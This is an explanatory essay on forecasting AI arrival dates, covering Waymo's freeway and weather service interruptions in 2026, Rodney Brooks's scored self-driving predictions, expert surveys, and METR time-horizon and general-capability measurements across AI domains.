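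In Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, described the obstacles that winter weather creates for self-driving cars. Snow and slush stick to the sensors. They also hide lane markings, so a car has to rely on its map and the vehicles around it. Partly cleared roads add to the difficulty, because people find the edge of the road from subtle cues that AI has trouble detecting. Black ice is almost invisible even to advanced sensors. Some problems have nothing to do with driving, such as where to let a passenger out when a snowbank blocks the kerb.

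Practice in snow also depends on the weather. After Waymo's cars arrived in Denver, they had hardly any snow to drive in because the city had its warmest and driest winter in decades.

### Why freeways came after city streets

Freeways are simpler than city streets in most respects, because traffic flows one way and there are no traffic lights and few pedestrians. But when something goes wrong, the higher speed makes a crash more severe and harder to avoid. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the energy of the same car at 25. Its braking distance grows in about the same proportion, so its sensors have to recognise an obstacle from much further away.

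Stopping, which many systems do by default when they fail, is also a poor response to trouble on a freeway. In a city, a car that fails can usually stop at the kerb or even in its lane and only delay the people behind it. On 31 March 2026, several of Baidu's taxis stopped in the main lanes of an expressway in Wuhan, some for more than half an hour, and other vehicles hit them from behind, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The police said nobody was hurt and provisionally blamed a system malfunction that may have affected up to 100 cars. Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers across the city were stuck for hours.

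Finally, serious failures are rare, so it takes a great deal of driving to measure them. Suppose they happen at random at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in m miles is

e^(−λm).

The chance of driving m miles without a serious failure falls to 5% when the failure rate per mile, λ, is about 3/m. A company that has driven m miles without one can therefore rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. The US has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars do better than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

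Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Injuries are common enough for 270 million miles to be informative, but these totals combine freeways with other roads. Freeway rides opened to the public only in November 2025, so there are fewer freeway miles to analyze. Freeways also have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a separate safety case for them needs more miles than the average. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles also keep changing, which makes the older miles weaker evidence about today's cars.

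There is far less data on driving in snow. Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions by October 2025. If that meant 60,000 miles without a serious failure, it would rule out only failure rates above one in 20,000 miles, roughly the distance an average American drives in a year and a half.

### The closures of 2026

Waymo's freeway service had trouble with construction zones. Before the launch, Waymo had shown reporters its cars coping with flooding, skidding vehicles and animals on the road. But in April and May 2026, cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway work zones. In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (Quartz, 2026).

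In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because some had entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that more than a dozen incidents led to the recall. The remedy was a software update. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and by November it also offered them in Austin.

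The fix didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

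On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News reported that Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every market the same day but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before the ban can end, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department gave no timetable, and by early December no one had announced that freeway rides would return.

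Floods and storms also interrupted service on city streets. On 20 May an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and sat for about an hour, a month after the company had restricted the conditions in which its cars operate because of flood risk. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities as more storms approached, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. In November its cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco. The following week, forecasters predicted a severe storm and the highest tides of the year, and the company paused its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. It gave no date for resuming, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026).

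Arrival in this technology is therefore reversible. Waymo's freeway service was open somewhere for only about three-quarters of the period from its launch to early December 2026. Let Aᵢ(t) equal 1 if service in domain i is open at date t, and 0 if it is not. Service can't be open before it has first arrived, so

P(Aᵢ(t) = 1) ≤ Fᵢ(t),

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by t. The right-hand side can only rise over time, but the left-hand side can fall. A confident forecast in October 2025 that freeways would be open to the public in December 2026 would have been wrong, even though they opened the following month.

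### Software, permission and choice

The date self-driving cars reached freeways depends on whether you count when the software could drive on them, when regulators approved it or when the company offered it to the public. The software could follow a freeway under supervision by about 2012. In March 2024, California's utilities commission approved an expansion of Waymo's paid service that included freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public 20 months later. For most of that time, the delay in California came from Waymo, which was still testing and not yet satisfied that the cars were ready, rather than from the law.

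If a company waits for the software to meet its own standard and for the law to allow the service, the date of public service is the latest of three dates:

T(public) = max(T(software), T(permission), T(company's decision)).

Any of the three can close a service after it opens. A state order now keeps Waymo off freeways in California. The order doesn't apply in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where Waymo chose to stop driving on freeways. Waymo also chose to pause Bay Area service for the storm, after city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. TNW reports that local rules blocked Waymo's plans in New York, so the lack of service there is little evidence of whether its cars could handle Manhattan.

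These causes call for different evidence, since test results and failure rates are informative about the software, while permission may depend on one viral video or a change of mayor. The causes also make domains depend on each other. A ban in one state closed freeways to self-driving cars in three others, because the same software drives everywhere and a fault found on one road raises doubts about the rest. A forecaster who treated Phoenix and Los Angeles freeways as independent would have missed that both could close on the same day.

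The table covers passenger services in the United States.

| Domain | First driverless public service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban streets | Waymo, near Phoenix, 2020 | Open |
| Dense city streets | Cruise, San Francisco, February 2022; Waymo there from November 2022 | Open in many cities; Waymo paused the Bay Area on 23 November and gave no date for resuming |
| Freeways | Waymo, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, 12 November 2025 | Suspended in all markets since 11 November; state ban in California |
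| Severe storms and flooding | No clear date | Waymo pauses service when it expects them |
| A city with heavy snowfall, on clear roads | Waymo, Denver, 1 September 2026 | Open |
| Falling or lying snow | No known case | No confirmed service |

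## How did forecasts about self-driving cars compare with what happened?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 dates that car companies and executives gave in the 2010s for self-driving cars. By his count, 18 of those dates had passed by the end of 2025, and none was met. Forecasts that treated different kinds of driving separately did better. They correctly predicted that services would begin in a few cities, with limits on where and when the cars ran. However, they tended to expect self-driving on freeways before city streets, and taxis near the end, which was nearly the reverse of what happened.

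### Promises with a single date

Car makers were promising self-driving cars long before the 2010s. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised them by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) recounts this history from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been the most prolific recent source of such promises. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) quotes a list of his promises that Victor Luckerson compiled for The Ringer. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) adds one from Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz.

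| Who and when | Promise | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler's chairman, 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025 | None by 2025; Daimler announced a "reality check" in 2019 |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Drivers still had to watch the road |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No such trip by May 2019 |
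| Musk, 2017 | People could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Still dangerous in May 2019 |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None at the end of 2020 |

Brooks copied his list from a website in March 2017, when most of the dates were still in the future, so he couldn't have chosen promises he already knew had failed. Brooks (2026) judges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that nobody has kept any of the 18 promises, even late. But he scores the list himself and doesn't count a car as driverless if people help it remotely, so a more lenient judge might accept a few as kept late.

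Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, does not excuse promises that the Covid pandemic interrupted. He argues that forecasts are too optimistic because forecasters leave too little room for unexpected events, and that Covid was only one of them.

Several of these promises were for a car that could drive itself anywhere (Level 5). Musk had promised that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020. Tesla missed that target, but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix that year. Musk's forecast did not indicate that a small service in dry suburbs would come first.

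Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before running the truck developer Aurora, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. In 2019 he told The Verge that he expected small deployments within five years, which did happen, and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

Brooks used only the longer figure. He argued that AGI should be able to drive at least as well as a person, so it can't arrive before cars that drive anywhere:

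T(AGI) ≥ T(driving anywhere).

That holds for any definition of AGI that includes driving. It implies a late date for AGI only if cars that can drive themselves anywhere will also come late. But Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years, as Luckerson quoted it, was for how long the cars would take to spread.

### Brooks's forecasts by condition

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* and promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. "No earlier than" (NET) a year means the event won't happen before that year, "by" (BY) a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" (NIML) means not before 2050. He wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations.

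These are the lines about where and how driverless cars would operate.

| Milestone | Brooks's date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | No known case |
| Such a lane with closer spacing and higher speeds | NET 2024 | No known case |
| Taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Right: Cruise opened in San Francisco in February 2022 |
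| Such taxis over a wider area in 10 major cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Right: Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025 and 13 areas by late 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Open, and probably right |
| Taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | NET 2032 | Probably wrong: Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
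| Taxis on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No known case |

Whether Brooks's prediction about the first self-driving taxis was right depends on what counts as a major city. Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, opened to the public in October 2020, more than a year before Brooks's earliest date. Brooks had already explained why he didn't count it: Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, remote staff oversaw the rides, and the cars didn't run in the rain. His objection about size is fair, but the one about rain isn't, because his prediction allowed limits on weather.

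The date on this line also changed. Brooks's tables listed it as 2022 until January 2021 and as 2021 from January 2022, though Brooks wrote in 2026 that he had never altered the text. The change may be a copying error, and it doesn't affect the verdict because Cruise opened after both dates.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and couldn't see how it would reach five times as many in 2027. He is probably right, but counting cities is complicated. Chandler is one of the 100 biggest cities by his own figure, so a single service area around Phoenix can include several of them.

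### What a "no earlier than" date can't get wrong

A "no earlier than" (NET) date puts only a lower bound on when an event will happen. "NET 2028" means that the cumulative probability of the event, F(t), is close to zero at the start of 2028. It doesn't specify how fast F rises afterwards, or whether it rises at all. The forecast is wrong if the event happens before 2028, but not if it happens in 2060 or never. A forecast of "NET 2019" for every milestone in the table would have been correct so far, but would have given readers very little information.

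Brooks's full table on cars has 18 lines, including some on electric and flying cars. Only the forecast about the ban on parking and human drivers has a "by" date, so it is the only one that could fail by the event coming too late. Brooks now says this date is "in grave danger" because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has given the idea any thought.

Brooks's forecast for electric cars shows how easily a "no earlier than" prediction can be correct. He said that they would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is correct, but anyone who took 2027 as a rough estimate of the date would have been badly misled. Brooks himself says the date is probably "wildly optimistic".

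Brooks has tried to correct for this in his marking. At the start of 2021 he marked his prediction about reserved freeway lanes as correct because no such lane existed. A year later he changed the mark to "too optimistic" because nobody was working on these lanes, which he had expected to be the safe way for self-driving cars to start using freeways. He asked whether he deserved any credit for having said that the lanes wouldn't come soon.

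Brooks's dates were still informative in 2018 because they conflicted with the claims of executives who were wrongly promising fully self-driving cars within two or three years. If Brooks had also given a date by which he thought each event was 90% likely, readers could have checked whether he was too cautious as well as too hopeful.

### Does remote help count?

Brooks's most serious possible error is his prediction about arbitrary pick-up points. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't accept that it was what people had been promised, because humans help the cars remotely. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have happened early but isn't what everyone expected.

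Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Other staff can give a car commands, such as telling it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often the cars need advice. Brooks reports a belief that they need it every few miles, but gives no data.

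A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports part of Brooks's case. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that some asked staff to confirm what to do. So many requests came at once that the answers were delayed, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Remote help that works for a few cars may therefore fail when a whole fleet needs it. Remote help also costs money, which reduces the saving from having no driver. Brooks had said from the start that the real test was whether the services made money. He put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether Waymo makes a profit.

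Critics reply that Brooks has changed his standard. His 2018 post didn't mention remote staff. In May 2019 he complained that words have little value if people can redefine them on a whim, and in the same post he gave three conditions for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, passengers from the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. Waymo's service in San Francisco meets all three.

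The critics are only partly right, because the condition is older than the services it excludes. In January 2019, Brooks had already written in *Predictions Scorecard* that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But the condition has since widened from remote driving to remote help. Waymo's staff mostly answer questions or suggest a path, while the car does the steering and braking. A car that stops safely and waits for advice can still meet the Level 4 standard.

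In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the condition for his 50-city prediction because, he said, the world had changed, and he allowed services with remote helpers to count. He expected to be right even under the looser condition. If he also relaxed it for his prediction about arbitrary pick-up points, he would have to count that prediction as a miss or raise a different objection.

Brooks does have one real shortfall to point to. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his door. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that in August 2026 a car again left him somewhere else, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. The milestone called for what an ordinary taxi can do, so the service fell short of it however one defines "driverless". But the shortfall is small next to a forecast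 that put the whole service at least five years after 2026.

Who seems right in such disputes can also depend on when the forecasts are judged. In January 2024, a few months after California suspended Cruise's permits, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo's cars were still running, and within a year Brooks was describing a service close to the one he had forecast for 2032.

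### What experts expected from each kind of driving

Brooks was one person with firm views, but researchers have also put similar questions to panels. In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (2014), Steven Underwood published a forecast from 20 experts in robotics, cars and transport. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymous answers and then answer again. The panel completed three rounds in a year. Underwood then put the questions to 228 people at a conference on automated vehicles and 157 at a conference of car engineers, but he showed them the panel's results first, so their answers weren't an independent check.

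The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) gives the dates by which more than half of the panel expected most of the systems to reach the market. The taxi date comes from WardsAuto.

| System | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttles in pedestrian areas | 2018 | A 2019 trial in South Australia still had two staff on board |
| Fail-safe freeway driving | 2020 | Public driverless rides began in November 2025, in taxis |
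| Fail-safe driving on city streets | 2025 | Driverless taxis reached dense city streets in 2022 |
| Fully automated taxi | About 2030 | Taxis with limits on where they run opened in 2020 |

"Fail-safe" meant that the car could stop itself safely if the driver didn't respond. The panel's forecast was about five years too early for freeways and, if taxis count, about three years too late for city streets. The panel was more confident about the freeway date. Underwood reports that its members agreed on freeways and shuttles but much less on city streets and full automation.

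The panel expected shuttles first, then freeways, city streets and taxis. Instead, taxis and driverless travel on public streets arrived together, and freeways followed. Part of the mistake came from the question, in which Underwood used the taxi as the example of full automation, a car that could handle all the roads and conditions that people do. No taxi meets that standard yet, so the 2030 forecast could still prove right. But a taxi company doesn't need such a car, because it can refuse trips outside the streets its cars can handle. A private buyer is more likely to want a car that goes everywhere.

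The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry leaders about separate uses of automated driving in 2021 and 2023 (McKinsey, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*). Respondents in 2023 expected delays of two or three years (McKinsey, *What is a self-driving car?*). McKinsey surveyed 91 decision-makers in January 2025 (Movemnt, *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*). McKinsey's *Where to next?* compares the 2023 and 2025 surveys.

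| Milestone | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Pilots of private cars that drive themselves in cities | 2030 | 2032 |
| Viable driverless trucking | 2031 | 2032 |

The surveys were about a year and a half apart, and the forecast dates moved back by almost as much. Respondents still expected robotaxis to arrive first, but this took little foresight because robotaxis were already carrying the public near Phoenix before McKinsey's first survey in 2021. The three forecasts also use different standards, with large scale for taxis, a pilot for private cars and viability for trucks, so the gaps between the dates don't measure how much harder one kind of driving is than another. Aurora's first driverless freight runs in April 2025 don't contradict the 2032 date for trucks, because that date is for viability.

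Expectations for private cars fell further. In 2023, 52% of the respondents thought that the mass market would move to cars that at least sometimes let the driver stop watching the road (Level 3 or higher). In 2025, only 39% expected this by 2035, and the largest group, 49%, expected advanced driver assistance instead. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* also treats private cars, robotaxis and trucks separately. It forecasts that assisted driving will dominate new private cars through 2035 and that large robotaxi services will stay limited to selected cities for a decade.

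### Why the expected order was wrong

In the United States, public driverless rides reached city streets before freeways, although freeways had looked like the natural place to start because self-driving was demonstrated there first. Brooks recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people inside, for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour. Public driverless freeway rides in the United States came 38 years later. The panel's freeway system still had a driver on board, and removing the driver made freeways hard.

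Brooks saw part of this difficulty and expected reserved lanes to solve it. He may have been right that keeping the cars away from human drivers would help. But the date of a milestone also depends on whether anyone tries to reach it, and the companies chose to make cars that could share ordinary roads. That choice also made his forecast about pick-up points wrong. He expected taxis that stopped at marked places, like buses, to spread to many cities before taxis could stop almost anywhere, but Waymo first made its service flexible in a few cities.

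Brooks was right about the broad pattern. In 2018 he wrote that driverless services would begin in parts of certain cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in certain weather. He also expected remote or human help to matter more than the headlines suggested, although his insistence on this makes his forecasts harder to score.

None of these forecasts gave a separate date for driving in snow. Brooks's table mentioned weather only as a limit on the first taxis, and it had no line for driverless taxis in ordinary freeway lanes. Even if all 18 of his lines had proved correct, a reader in 2018 could not have learned from them whether snow or freeway driving would come first.

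## How far apart are AI abilities in different domains, and do they rise together?

In mid-2025, AI systems could complete software, science and mathematics tasks that take people an hour or more. When they had to click through websites and desktop programs, they could complete only tasks that take a person a minute or two. At the rate both abilities were improving, the second was about two years behind the first. Self-driving car software was improving several times more slowly. Most abilities that researchers measure have risen together so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that their arrival dates will move together too.

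### Task length as a common scale

An 80% score in a mathematics contest is hard to compare with a 40% score on a test of computer use, because the tests differ in difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addresses this by grading tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took when they succeeded. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success.

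To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a system with horizon h, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))).

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's average slope on its software tasks was about 0.6, so each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

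A system with a horizon of 100 minutes and that slope would have a 65% chance of success on a 50-minute task and a 35% chance on a 200-minute task. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes and, if the curve held that far out, 99% of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

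A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system with that horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because people could divide them up.

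### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon measure by reanalysing nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks with public scores for many AI systems and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where the researchers had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, they estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where they had only one overall percentage, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce it. They also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

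| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and code | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | From a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

METR's software tasks were in the middle of the leading group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the weakness in computer use. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that they caused 75% of the failures it examined. Progress was exponential or faster in every domain where METR could measure a trend.

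A time horizon is informative only in domains where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The method didn't suit questions about videos, because long videos were only slightly harder than short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long film may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

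METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy, and several of the human completion times are estimates. A more basic problem is that these benchmarks barely touch the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which makes it easy to train AI on them, so METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same field. People may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. These biases would make AI's abilities look more even, and faster to improve, than they are across the whole economy.

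METR based the driving figure on the average time between failures, which is already a usable measure for a car, rather than on benchmark results. The figure covers one company's software, so it may not apply to Waymo's.

### Differences in level and differences in growth

A domain can be behind because its horizon is short or because its horizon is growing slowly, and these have very different effects on arrival dates. If the horizon in domain i is hᵢ today and doubles every dᵢ months, it reaches a required length H after

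dᵢ × log₂(H/hᵢ) months.

Suppose the horizon in one domain is 1/64 as long as in a leading domain. It needs six doublings to reach the leader's present horizon, because 2⁶ = 64. This takes two years at four months per doubling and ten years at 20 months. The table also gives the date for a harder standard, eight times the leader's present horizon. The leader's horizon doubles every four months, so it reaches this standard in one year.

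| Doubling time of the domain behind | Reaches leader's present horizon | Reaches eight times that horizon | Lag at the harder standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | In 2 years | In 3 years | 2 years |
| 20 months | In 10 years | In 15 years | 14 years |

Computer use was behind by a factor of 40 to 100, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years. If the domain behind grows as fast as the one ahead, as computer use did, the lag is the same whatever the standard, but if it grows more slowly, the lag gets longer as the standard rises.

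The level of AI time horizons is harder to measure than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would shift the forecast date for a capability by about five months in a domain where the horizon doubles every four months, and by two years in one where it doubles every 20 months.

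Comparisons of growth rates across domains are less reliable because the rates depend on the slope, β. If a system's log-odds of success rise by 1.8 in a year, its horizon doubles three times when β is 0.6 but six times when β is 0.3. The true slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, is much steeper than 0.6, and METR found that its shortcut exaggerated the growth there. METR couldn't check the slope for computer use because it had no results on individual tasks. The finding that computer use was improving as fast as code therefore depends partly on an assumed slope.

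### The figures in late 2026

The levels from July 2025 are out of date. Doubling every four months would have raised a 100-minute horizon 16-fold over the next 16 months, to about 27 hours, and the actual pace in software was a little faster. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If computer use started 50 times behind software and improved at the same rate, its horizon would now be between half an hour and an hour. This projection from the 2025 figures is loose because the rate for computer use is assumed.

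Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In May 2026, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update added much longer ones. Changes in the tasks have shifted earlier estimates considerably. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less, according to its post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

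The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models did badly at designing new AI evaluations, which METR's staff judged, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are relevant to AI research, so even within that field a forecaster may need separate dates for writing code and for deciding what is worth coding.

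### Answering once and answering every time

A horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to whether a system can do something simple every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model can't pass by getting one version right.

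The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had several tries and only had to succeed once, they reached 100%. But when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

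Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, so the companies' usual way of raising performance helps least where models make the most mistakes. The exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

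These results measure how far a demonstration is from reliable performance. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with errors at random, has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If the errors are concentrated in a few kinds of step, it will do better on work that avoids those steps and much worse on work that includes them. A company that wants to automate a task with many visual steps may therefore have to wait until long after models first complete it.

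### Is there one general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability he called g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 by treating 14 benchmarks as a battery of mental tests. The scores strongly tended to rise and fall together.

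Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a forecasting tool on this pattern. They gave each model m a single capability Cₘ, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(Cₘ − D_b)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time horizon, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one number per model accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The same number also predicted METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms. An earlier approach, the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, also combined benchmarks into overall measures but assumed a link to the computing power used in training.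 Ho and colleagues needed no such assumption.

The research group Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from 41 benchmarks. Scores on two benchmarks in the same category correlate only a little more strongly than scores on two from different categories. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them.

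Beyond the general factor, models differ in a small but recognisable way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination gave positive weight to every benchmark and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise. The second was high for models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

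Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that companies aim for different strengths. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as they acknowledge, so a general factor in those subjects may not extend to tasks such as folding laundry or running a meeting.

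A single scale of ability fits less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and doctoral-level science questions almost impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Human level therefore falls at a different point on the scale for each kind of test. Even if one general ability drives all AI progress, AI will pass human level in different domains at different times.

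### Why correlated scores don't settle the dates

A joint forecast of arrival dates has to estimate whether coding capabilities would also arrive later than expected in a future where robotics arrived late. The general factor doesn't by itself show that arrival dates are strongly dependent in this way, because it reflects correlations between scores across models that already exist.

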